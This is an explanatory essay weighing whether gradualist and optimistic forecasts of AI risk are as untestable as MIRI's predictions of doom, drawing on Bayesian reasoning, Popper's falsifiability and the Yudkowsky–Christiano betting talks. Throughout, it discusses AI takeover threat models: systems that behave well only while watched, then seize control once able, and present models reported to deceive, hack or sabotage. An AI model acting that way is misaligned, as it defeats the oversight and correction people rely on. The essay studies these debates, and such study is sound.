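# Are gradualist and optimistic views of AI risk as untestable as predictions of doom?

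## The views in dispute and the charge of untestability

Researchers who study AI risk disagree about whether advanced AI will end in disaster and whether anyone could find out in advance. Both disagreements concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment is hard to inspect because engineers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. Instead, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers using trillions of words of text. As Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, nobody can tell what the system will do by reading the finished numbers. Developers therefore learn about a system largely by testing it, and much of the dispute is about what they can learn from those tests.

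### Before and after

The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present methods, every person on Earth will die. They define superintelligence as a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

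The central difficulty the book describes is the gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". The decisive moment is the crossing from one to the other, when an AI system could first take control if it tried, and safeguards must already work by then.

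Yudkowsky and Soares argue that tests done before that moment are a poor guide to what follows it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the problem to choosing a dictator. Suppose you test whether your colleague Bob can be trusted with absolute power over the country by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he will do with an army. Likewise, developers can safely test only AI systems that see no realistic chance of taking over, but they need to know how a system will behave when it does see one. Developers could try to trick a weaker system into believing it has the chance, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system dumb enough to fall for the trick is not the one anyone needs to know about.

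Others accept this much too. Carlsmith (2025) writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that developers need an AI to behave well once going rogue is a real option, and that they cannot safely test for this directly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of Yudkowsky's most persistent critics, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with a further claim, which Christiano rejects, that experiments and failures before the critical try can teach nothing about alignment.

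The sharp-threshold view holds that danger arrives at one capability level, past which nobody can correct a failure of alignment. This is a stronger claim than that a decisive moment exists. "Sharp" refers to the loss of any chance to correct mistakes, not to how fast AI improves. A defender of the book, commenting on a critical review by Boaz Barak, distinguished failures that people can observe and learn from and a failure that "kills the observer", and added that a smooth path from one to the other does not remove the need to generalise across the gap. Yudkowsky has likewise denied that the argument needs a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. Collier (2025) reports that denial in *More Was Possible* but does not accept it, arguing that the book's certainty of doom is very hard to believe without some radical discontinuity. Kraus similarly complains that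 Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect so clean a break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to be a point of no return.

### Gradual is not the same as good

The gradualist view is that capability, impact and danger grow through many intermediate stages, in which problems appear and people can work on them. Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, holds a clear version of this view. He writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, will not arrive in a discrete "AGI moment". He argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that this is because an AI's skills do not line up with a person's, so different skills will pass the human level at different times. Meanwhile, the people using AI to defend themselves and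 to study AI will grow more capable too.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same point using Microsoft as an example. Nobody could easily switch Microsoft off like a tool, yet Microsoft could not easily conquer the world. Barnett et al. expect AI systems to go through a similar intermediate stage, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they expect people to find and fix problems along the way.

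A gradualist can still expect AI to change the world quickly. Christiano expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as humans do and getting steadily better at it, with no crucial threshold at which self-improvement begins. But he thinks going from "large impact on the world" to "unrecognizably transformed world" will more likely take years than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. According to a second-hand report in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, he now gives only a 40% chance to slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles within one.

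The optimistic view is that the outcome will probably be good. Gradualists may or may not hold this view, and the same is true of people who reject gradualism, so there are four possible positions.

| | Expects disaster, or gives it a substantial chance | Expects a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp threshold** | Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No one in this exchange |
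| **Gradual** | Christiano, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* | Barnett and colleagues |

Someone could consistently hold the view in the empty cell, believing in a single point of no return while trusting that alignment will hold when it comes. Yudkowsky may once have held a similar view. According to Collier, he founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build a superintelligence and only later began trying to prevent one.

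Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup. His cell in the table needs this explanation because critics of the sharp-threshold view often write as if gradual progress were reassuring in itself. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives his estimates as a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The larger figure includes wars, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments as well as takeover. Because 46% leaves a slightly better than even chance of things going well, the table's left-hand column refers to a substantial chance rather than an expectation.

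Barnett, in the opposite cell, has put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at below 20%. Christiano puts the chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover at 11%. These are different events, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the two men clearly don't disagree widely about how likely mass death is. They differ more over what else could go wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects intermediate stages and is alarmed. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he holds that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current trajectory will not provide that time.

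### The charge

On 29 May 2024 MIRI published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, which stated its aim of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI also explained that it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because the ones that worried it most "can't really be shown in a demo", and that by the time they could be, it would be too late.

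Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, replied underneath. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% if the world did not pause. Barnett's reply can be set out as an argument:

1. A model of the world that supports such sweeping claims at such high confidence should almost certainly also yield new predictions about the period before the catastrophe, which others could use to check it.
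2. MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom". Their theories therefore "appear unfalsifiable".
3. The record of past technologies gives doom a low prior, the prior being the probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence in question is counted.
4. So people should generally be sceptical of a purely theoretical case for doom, especially a vague one that offers nothing to verify in the meantime.

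Barnett argued that a claim which starts out improbable stays improbable if its holders offer nothing that could make it more probable. This is different from saying that a claim is false because nobody can test it. He also attributed to Yudkowsky the defence that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. He dismissed this as a "cop-out" that reverses the usual pattern in forecasting without good reason.

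Eighteen months later Barnett returned to the subject with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, this time to criticize the book. They have a stake in the question, and their essay opens by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory supported by evidence from existing systems. Barnett and colleagues concede that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence, a point that summaries of the charge tend to omit. But they call a theory of how AI training works "functionally unfalsifiable" if its only testable consequences concern future superintelligences.

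Barnett and colleagues also write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, and did not predict that AI with today's command of language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. When that happened, they write, the pair said their theories had always been compatible with it. Yudkowsky and Soares may have reinterpreted their old claims, or the claims may have been vague enough to fit anything, but Barnett and colleagues think the result is the same either way.

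They also object to how the book treats good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, since its makers trained it to sound friendly. Their critics reply that one could say the same of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that idea is implausible without specific evidence.

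There are really two accusations in the essay, and they call for different answers. One is that the theory predicts nothing before the end. The other is that it does predict something, and that the prediction has gone badly: the authors say the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and people rarely if ever do. (Yudkowsky and Soares have their own list of misbehaviour by present models, and the two sides read it in opposite ways.)

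Critics call the sharp-threshold view untestable because, they say, it predicts nothing distinctive before the catastrophe. Some of these critics expect AI to go well, but others do not. Collier, who worries about superintelligent AI, finds the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence", because the authors cite facts about current AI when these help and fall back on pure reason when they do not. Barak calls the book's outlook "anti empirical". He has the impression that no success in alignment research could change the authors' minds, since any such success would by definition come from the "before" period.

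Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept the description. They say they often hear that they are asking for something unscientific. In their supplement, they reply that designers of space probes also cannot test in the environment that matters, and that nature is sometimes unfair in this way.

### What the other side is claiming

Kokotajlo gave the symmetry reply to Barnett in the discussion of MIRI's strategy. On this account, a theory is testable only relative to another theory. If doom and its denial lead people to expect the same observations until some date, neither can be tested against the other before then. Gradualist and optimistic views would then be exactly as untestable as predictions of doom until that date.

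Whether that is so depends on what gradualists and optimists are claiming, and they usually claim several things at once. The Mechanize essay, for example, says that OpenAI's language models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company deployed them, observed problems and patched them. This describes a past trend, which justifies confidence about superintelligence only if three further conditions hold. The trend has to continue through the next few models. It also has to continue once a model could win if it resisted. And the people in charge have to keep looking for problems and fixing them when doing so may require large sacrifices. Any of these conditions could fail even if the others held.

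A trend claim is a prediction about a measurable quantity over the next months or years. For example, Barak cites a graph by the evaluation organisation METR, on which the length of task that AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. He infers that there will be non-trivial gaps between an AI that matches a top cybersecurity expert, one that matches a top hacking team and one that matches a leading state. He also expects that, if alignment work fails, the tendency of AI systems to act covertly for their own ends will grow over successive generations and become visible in the real world well before it could kill everyone. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, relies on a trend of this sort when he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can evolve their safeguards incrementally along with their models.

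A carry-over claim is the further claim that a trend seen so far will hold at and after the decisive moment. Barak pictures a sequence of problems, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, in which researchers only ever have to generalise from the first *n* to the next one. On this picture, the step at which takeover becomes possible is one more step of the same kind. He does not believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after one more burst of training. His view is conditional on the dangerous systems being scaled-up versions of current ones. If they need a completely different approach, he thinks people should expect them later and regard the present line of development as less risky. Christiano similarly argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one drastic transfer from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training as intelligence gradually rises.

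Response claims are about how people will act. One example is the claim that there will be usable warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events, short of catastrophe, that people recognise and respond to in ways that lower the risk. Kraus thinks that job losses, scams and bioterrorism incidents on the way to superintelligence could alarm the public and drive governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks".

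Gradualists also disagree about whether people will notice problems and correct them. Barnett and colleagues expect people to "observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". Barak expects the failures to be visible but allows that people might explain them away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". Christiano is more pessimistic, seeing no guarantee of a "fire alarm" and a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if everyone agreed about the danger. In 2019 he thought humanity was as likely as not to rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

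## Two meanings of "untestable", and whether the charge cuts both ways

Kokotajlo's symmetry reply turns the accusation back on the accuser. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Until the decisive moment, the sharp-threshold view and its rivals predict the same observations.
2. Testability is a relation between two theories. One theory is testable against another when the two lead people to expect different observations.
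3. So if the sharp-threshold view is untestable against its rivals until the decisive moment, its rivals are equally untestable against it.

The conclusion does follow, because if one view predicts something different from another, the second also predicts something different from the first. Anyone who rejects the reply must therefore deny either that the forecasts coincide or that testability is a relation between views. Whether the forecasts coincide is a factual question about what each side has committed itself to. Whether testability is a relation is partly a question about how to use the word, though the answer matters more than that suggests.

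### The burning room

Kokotajlo had made the argument before he used it on Barnett, in the comments on *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself*. The post proposed that OpenAI stake its reputation on a public, falsifiable claim about its ability to control AI, ideally one on which optimists and MIRI disagree. A critic in the comments called it an "absolutely immense red flag" that MIRI claimed deep insight into intelligence and was nearly certain of doom because of it, yet made no unusual predictions about intelligence in the meantime. The critic argued that someone who predicts an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky the asteroid will appear before everyone moves into bunkers, and that someone who predicts a supernatural doom should be able to produce a miracle or two. The critic added that people who didn't insist on this in the past ended up in cults.

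Kokotajlo answered with the internet cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. A person who says the fire will kill the dog also expects the room to get hotter and brighter. Those predictions can be tested against the view of someone who thinks the fire will die down, and the rising heat bears them out. But they can't settle a disagreement with someone who thinks the fire will grow and the dog will somehow be fine, because both people expect the heat.

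He thinks AI pessimists are in the same position. Their predictions could be tested against the views of people who thought AGI was impossible in our lifetimes, or who expected it to be a tool rather than an agent, or a bundle of separate modules rather than one system. They cannot be tested against the views of the smaller group who also expected unified, agent-like AGI but believe it will not cause a disaster.

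He returned to the argument in 2024, in the discussion under MIRI's strategy post, after talking it over with Barnett in person. He wrote that falsifiability is "a symmetric two-place relation", so a critic in Barnett's position should say more than that doom is unfalsifiable. In his view, the critic should say that he finds doom less likely on other grounds, and that he expects to keep thinking so because no observation will come along to change his mind.

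Kokotajlo also complained that MIRI's critics had changed their objection. In his account, MIRI said that AGI was coming and that it would kill everyone, and everyone else denied both claims. As evidence grew that AGI was coming, he says, the others conceded the first claim and then called the second unfalsifiable. The complaint is fair against anyone who did this, but Kokotajlo names no one who did, and it would not show that the second claim is true.

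### Popper's definition

In the usual sense, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, a single theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. EBSCO's *Falsifiability rule* explains that, on this account, a test is meaningful only if the theory runs a real risk of failing it. According to *Falsifiability and physics*, in the physics magazine *Symmetry*, Popper was criticizing Freudian psychology and Stalinist history, which he thought were vague or flexible enough to fit any evidence.

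Another commenter, Martin Randall, used this definition against Kokotajlo in a reply that opens "Falsifiability is not symmetric." One of his examples compares the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. His return tomorrow would refute the second theory, but no finite period without it could refute the first. Randall's other example concerns three theories about the sky: that it is green, that it is not green, and that it could be either. Looking out of the window would refute one of the first two, but no observation could refute the third.

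Kokotajlo replied that both examples change once people hold their theories with degrees of confidence. Believers in the Second Coming must give at least some small probability to its happening tomorrow, while unbelievers give it roughly none. Each day that passes without it is therefore very slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days would all but refute it. The noncommittal theory about the sky also becomes less likely, relative to a rival theory that the sky is blue, whenever people look up and see blue.

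He added that a strict reading of Popper would rule out all of mainstream cosmology. Cosmologists' theories give every possible experience a tiny probability of occurring in a "Boltzmann brain", a mind formed by random motions of matter, so strictly speaking no experience contradicts them. Randall replied that these theories come with background assumptions, including that the observer is not a Boltzmann brain, which make them falsifiable.

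By this point, as Randall said, the two were mostly disputing a definition. Randall would keep "falsifiable" for Popper's sense and call two theories with the same predictions "indistinguishable", as physicists do when they ask whether rival interpretations of quantum mechanics can be told apart. He is right that Barnett was using the word in its standard sense. But Kokotajlo's relation is more useful to someone who has to choose between views and wants to know which observations would favour one over another.

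Popper's definition picks out a fault that Kokotajlo's can hide. A claim that something can happen, with no date attached, can be confirmed but never refuted. Randall listed the predictions he could find in *The Power of Intelligence*, MIRI's first blog post, from 2007. They included that an AI can make money, that an AI can be charismatic and that an AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought they had aged very well, but nothing could have refuted them. If the chatbots of 2025 had been charmless, a later AI could still have been charming.

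### The two definitions in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, which governs how evidence should change probabilities, makes the difference between the definitions exact. In its odds form it reads:

**odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio**

The odds compare two hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. An observation with a likelihood ratio of two doubles the odds and counts as one bit of evidence. Barnett's ceiling of 20% for doom is odds of one to four, and the 80% he attributed to several people at MIRI is odds of four to one. Moving from his number to theirs takes a combined likelihood ratio of 16, or four bits, if we ignore that their figure assumes no pause in AI development.

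In these terms, Kokotajlo calls two theories untestable against each other over some period if every possible observation in that period has a likelihood ratio of one. This relation is symmetric because swapping the theories inverts the ratio, and the inverse of one is one. Popper's definition applies to a single theory, which is testable if it gives some possible observation a probability of zero. Making that observation would reduce the theory's odds to zero against any rival that allowed it, and no later evidence could raise them again. Few real theories rule anything out so completely, so in practice people relax "zero" to "very low".

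A vague theory spreads probability thinly over many outcomes. Suppose that next year researchers either will or won't catch AI systems sabotaging their developers' work. A specific theory gives sabotage a low probability, while a vague theory gives both outcomes equal probability.

| | Researchers catch sabotage | Researchers catch none |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the specific theory | 10% | 90% |
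| Probability under the vague theory | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 to 1 for the vague theory | 1.8 to 1 for the specific theory |

Kokotajlo is right that this tests both theories, because either result changes the odds between them. But the vague theory can lose at most one bit on this question, because no rival can give the actual result more than twice the probability that the vague theory gave it. The specific theory could lose more than three bits, because if sabotage occurred, a rival that had predicted it with certainty would have given it ten times the probability that the specific theory did.

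This is what makes Randall's best argument good. He wrote that a theory that allows everything its rival allows, and more, is "less empirically vulnerable" than the rival, and in that relative sense unfalsifiable. People miss this asymmetry if they ask only whether two theories can be tested against each other.

It does not refute the symmetry reply, though. If the sharp-threshold view allows everything gradualists expect and much more, it assigns a lower probability than they do to the things they expect. The two views then predict different observations, so the reply fails because of its opening premise rather than its definition of testability. The views can also be tested against each other. Each time a narrow gradualist forecast comes true, the sharp-threshold view should become slightly less credible, and each time one fails, it should become more credible by a somewhat larger amount.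 Critics cannot consistently say both that the two views agree about everything before the catastrophe and that only one of them is untestable.

### Growing more confident

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a different criticism in the same thread. MIRI's researchers seemed to have grown more confident of doom over the years. An observation should raise your confidence in a theory only if the theory made that observation more likely, and in that case the opposite observation would have had to lower your confidence. Turner concluded that the theory "was falsifiable this whole time", although people sympathetic to MIRI tended to deny it.

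The principle behind this is one that Yudkowsky himself named, in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example is the witch trials, as witnessed by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of the accused. If a woman fled after someone denounced her, her flight proved her guilt. If she stayed, then the devil had detained her. Spee had seen enough cases to notice that every possible behaviour counted as proof. As a matter of probability that cannot be right, because the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence has to equal the average of what it would be afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is:

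**P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)**

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H once you have seen E. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, failing to see E must lower it.

The two shifts need not be the same size. The Alignment Forum's reference entry, also called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way must balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. Suppose you are 80% confident of something and see a 10% chance of a discovery that would cut your confidence to 35%. In the other 90% of cases, your confidence should rise to 85%. Someone can therefore reasonably expect to become slightly more pessimistic in most years, provided they also see a small chance of news that would make them much less pessimistic.

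It is a mistake to become more pessimistic whatever happens. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* applies the rule to a remark of this kind by Yudkowsky. If every possible observation would raise your confidence, then your confidence is too low and you should raise it now. Once you have done that, some observations would have to lower it.

Duncan Sabien, who endorses the book's argument, effectively accepts Turner's conclusion. He holds that current systems are bearing out core MIRI predictions about how machines at this level of sophistication would go wrong, citing emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies (measurable stand-ins for a goal that stop tracking it under pressure). If these count in MIRI's favour, a generation of AI systems without them would have counted against it.

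Turner's argument also creates a difficulty for the critics. It implies that if the sharp-threshold view predicts nothing about today's language models, their helpfulness is no evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues want to say both that the theory has no testable consequences before superintelligence and that the good behaviour of present systems counts against it. Both claims can hold only if one is about an old version of the theory and the other is about a revised version, which is roughly what they suspect has happened.

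The obvious reply to Turner is that people learn things without observing anything. One commenter pointed out that a mathematician can learn something from one day to the next with no new data from the senses. Someone who worked on "a heavily empirical team at a heavily empirical lab" also defended theoretical reasoning in the thread. Turner agreed and said he had written "empirical" evidence specifically to leave room for such reasoning.

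Bayes's rule in its textbook form describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of every hypothesis. Real people haven't done this, so they can reasonably change their beliefs when they discover a new consequence. MIRI's researchers, for example, could have become more pessimistic by finding that one proposed solution after another did not work on paper.

This is a defense of the growth in confidence, but it gives outsiders little to check. Barnett had asked for predictions that would help *other people* judge the theory, and a commenter who had grown more pessimistic offered some. Over time he had noticed people giving invalid reasons for their beliefs about alignment, and strategies whose flaws were becoming easier to see. From this he predicted that there would still be no clear theory of alignment, and that people would still hold consensus views more firmly than their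 reasoning justified. These predictions have a real chance of failing, but they must be about equally likely to come true whether the pessimists or the optimists are right. Barnett, who thinks that developers can find and patch problems as they go, has no particular reason to expect a clear theory of alignment either.

### Who would see the refutation

The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable by Popper's definition. It would be false if someone built a superintelligence with something like present methods and people went on living alongside it. The opposite claim, that people would survive, is also falsifiable because everyone's death would contradict it, but nobody would be alive to record that result.

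So if a refutation has to be something that a human being could witness, the prediction of doom passes Popper's test and its denial fails. Pessimists could in principle claim this reversal of the untestability charge as a point in their favour, but they would gain nothing by it, because the only way to run the test is to build the machine, which they are asking people not to do. The result would also come too late to help anyone deciding today whether to support a ban.

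The missing witnesses also distort the score. Everyone who ever looks back over predictions of human extinction will be alive, and so will find that none has come true. They would find this whether the danger had been negligible or enormous, as long as they were among the lucky. A long list of failed prophecies of the end of the world is therefore less damaging than the same number of failed prophecies about, say, house prices, where both kinds of result leave someone to record them. (It still tells against any prophet whose theory also implied lesser disasters that people would have lived to see.)

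Pessimists have to say how long people must survive before the claim counts as refuted, because a hostile superintelligence might prefer to wait until it no longer needed human labour. If neither one year nor ten years of peaceful coexistence is enough, the claim becomes like Randall's theory of the Second Coming, which no uneventful day can contradict outright. Pessimists who can't give a date need to at least describe what the waiting would look like.

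The point about witnesses strictly applies only to extinction. In the 2024 discussion, Kokotajlo put the chance that AI literally kills everyone below 50%, and the chance of something comparably bad above 50%. If AI systems took over and kept some people alive, those people could see that the optimists had been wrong, though they couldn't do anything about it.

### Theories and the people who hold them

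This dispute is heated in large part because people conflate a theory with its defenders. Kokotajlo separates the question of whether two theories make different predictions from the question of whether a person looks for those differences and bets on them. He thinks talk of falsifiability is useful for the second question. Good forecasters look for disagreements they can bet on, while fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything their listeners don't already expect. Kokotajlo judged MIRI better than the average intellectual in this respect but not among the best, and suspected that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky.

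Barnett's answers in the thread support the distinction. Kokotajlo asked whether Barnett would make the same complaints about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years, and he would not tend to call Kokotajlo's opinions "unfalsifiable". Kokotajlo replied that he saw his opinions as similar to MIRI's, only less extreme. He thinks it is plausible, but not most likely, that AI will kill everyone, and he does not expect an especially sharp break in how AI systems behave as they become more capable. If Barnett does not call views so close to MIRI's unfalsifiable because Kokotajlo makes forecasts, then much of the charge must concern MIRI's habits rather than the idea that AI will end in catastrophe.

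Those habits have annoyed other people too. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, quotes a complaint about how rarely anyone bets or makes quantitative predictions on the subject. Its author had tried and failed to agree on a bet with Soares. By this account, Christiano had also tried with Yudkowsky, and the two agreed on little more than a bet about when AI would solve a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the author thought was a weak test of existential risk.

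A refusal to bet is some evidence that a person may be less sure than he sounds, or may not know what his theory implies. But there are also innocent reasons to refuse. A pessimist who wins a bet on extinction can't collect, so the other side has to pay him first, and he repays the money with interest if the world is still there. That leaves him in debt for years. And if the two theories agree about the near future, their holders have nothing to bet on in that period.

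The standard also applies to optimists. A company that says its methods will keep working can state in advance what failure would look like and what it would do then, as in the proposal that OpenAI wager itself. Kokotajlo claims that pessimists have been unusually good at writing down explicit arguments for others to attack. He asks readers to imagine the roles reversed, with optimists publishing long arguments that AI will go well by default while a loose crowd of sceptics demands a falsifiable claim. Kokotajlo is judging his own side, however, and Barnett plainly disagrees, having found MIRI's arguments too informal and too dependent on metaphor to answer precisely.

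### Why "untestable" does not mean "false"

An untestable claim can still be true. If doom and its denial can't be tested against each other until the decisive moment, a rule that untestable claims are false would imply that both are false, but one of them must be true.

True claims can also be untestable for particular people. According to a widely held picture of the universe's future, every galaxy outside our own neighbourhood will have faded from view in roughly 100 billion years. Astronomers living then would see only one galaxy, surrounded by empty space. If one of them proposed that billions of others existed, they would be right, but nobody could check.

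Barnett's argument from a low prior does not need the rule that untestable claims are false, and the symmetry reply does not affect it, because two theories can be equally untestable without being equally credible. "The bridge will hold" and "the bridge will hold until Tuesday and then collapse" fit every crossing so far equally well, but nobody gives them the same odds. If fitting past observations equally well made theories equally credible, people could never learn anything about the future from the past. Kokotajlo does not claim otherwise. He says that when theories make the same predictions, people should use the other tools of science, such as examining assumptions and comparing how simple the theories are, which moves the dispute to the prior.

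In *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, the philosopher John Norton argues that falsifiability was always the wrong criterion, and that good science differs from bad in how strongly the evidence supports it. This standard is no easier on the sharp-threshold view, since its proponents would have to show what supports it rather than what could refute it. Barnett and colleagues ask what evidence supports the book's chapter on misalignment. They count a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words of vignettes about an imaginary AI company, but find no evidence from existing systems that shows the predicted failures.

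Confidence about an end result can be sound even when the path to it is unpredictable, though it is reasonable to be suspicious when someone is very confident of a claim that nobody can check. A commenter gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute, which is practically certain to decay within an hour even though nobody can predict exactly when. Barnett accepted that such cases exist, but replied that physicists and chemists have strong evidence for the laws that make their end states predictable. He said he had yet to see a comparable reason to think AGI leads to one particular outcome however people build it.

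"Untestable" can also mean only that nobody has thought of the test yet. In a discussion of true theories that people might have been unable to check, one participant imagined a community that had always lived in an underground bunker. Newton's claim that all objects attract one another would look absurd there, since things fall down and don't drift towards each other. Another participant pointed out that the community could easily test the claim with the Cavendish experiment, which measures the faint pull between heavy weights in a room. Their difficulty would be thinking of the hypothesis. The first participant conceded the point, because people can reach a hypothesis by theorising, as they did with the dangers of AI before anyone had built a powerful AI.

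## Which views commit themselves to more before a catastrophe

Kokotajlo assumes in his reply that the sharp-threshold view and its rivals lead people to expect the same observations until the decisive moment. In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find out whether this was true of their own views. They argued for several days in an online chat, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and a few others. MIRI published the logs. Christiano was willing to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose. The talks revealed real differences but led to little beyond the bet on the mathematics olympiad.

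### Two forecasts of world output

Christiano's test for slow takeoff, from a 2018 essay, is whether world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The usual rate before 2021 was 3–4%, at which output doubles in about twenty years.

Christiano expects slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one and will already transform the economy. Similarly, he thinks that if some AI could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

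Yudkowsky said he mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". He argued that a company can already design a vaccine in a day but then spends years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs vaccines in an hour adds almost nothing to output. He also expects self-improving AI to cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile, where neutrons from one round of fission set off the next. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing in an almost identical pile where each leads to 1.001. If AI crosses a similar threshold, the version just before it need not have made anyone much money.

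Expecting ordinary growth until the end is also a prediction about every year until then, and an AI boom would count against it. Yudkowsky accepted this. He said that 10% growth in a year, if AI had clearly caused it, would look much more like Christiano's story than his own. He would be "very pleasantly surprised" if people spent five years using AI systems that dramatically raised world output, though he did not rule it out.

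Christiano thought 10% growth in some year before any catastrophe was very likely, and suggested that he and Yudkowsky bet on it. "But you don't get to win until doom," he added. Everyone could see Christiano win if that growth came, but a year without it would not make him lose, because he never said when it would come. He loses only if output doubles within a year and no four-year doubling came first. On Yudkowsky's account, that would happen when an AI was already taking the solar system apart.

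On world output, only the pessimist's prediction can be proved wrong while people are still alive to see it. Critics usually say the opposite about the two views.

But even Christiano's win might come late. Suppose growth accelerates so that successive doublings take four years, two years and one year. The four-year doubling would end only three years before the one-year doubling ended. Growth would pass 10% somewhat earlier, but Christiano conceded that even this sign "might be too late to be helpful".

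A bet on economic output would also settle only how quickly things change. Yudkowsky imagined a world in which AI doubled the economy over four years before anyone built dangerous AI, and commented that everyone still dies. Christiano regards the basic danger of misaligned AI as almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff.

### What Christiano was willing to risk

On most other questions, Christiano committed himself to more than Yudkowsky did. He predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double annually. He said he would be surprised if any clever new idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing power.

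Christiano also named results that would count against his view, such as DeepMind beating Google Brain at machine translation the following year with a tenth of the computing power. He counted one past result as evidence against his view too. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had cut the computing needed for English–German translation by a factor of about 100 in the paper that introduced it.

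He even forecast that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its large markup and fall behind other companies exposed to AI. The forecast failed badly, and Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. But many people who expected gradual progress would never have made that forecast.

Yudkowsky was less specific than Christiano. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano named a path for the technology and he bet on "literally anything else but that". Cotra noticed the same difference in their views on how long AI would take to go from below human ability to far above it. Christiano said "no way" to two hours and thought two years likely, while Yudkowsky seemed to say "who knows" about the whole range of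 times.

Yudkowsky sometimes made predictions that could be checked. He told Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, that he expected AGI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and changed "expect" to something closer to "would not be surprised if", which is very hard to disprove. Companies now sell driverless rides in several American cities, so his original prediction was wrong.

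Suppose a gradualist gives an 80% chance that some trend in AI will hold for another year, and a sharp-threshold forecaster, who expects more surprises, gives 50%. If the trend holds, the odds favouring the gradualist's view over the other forecaster's rise by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. If it breaks, they fall by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The gradualist's more specific forecast would therefore lose more support if the trend broke than it would gain if the trend held.

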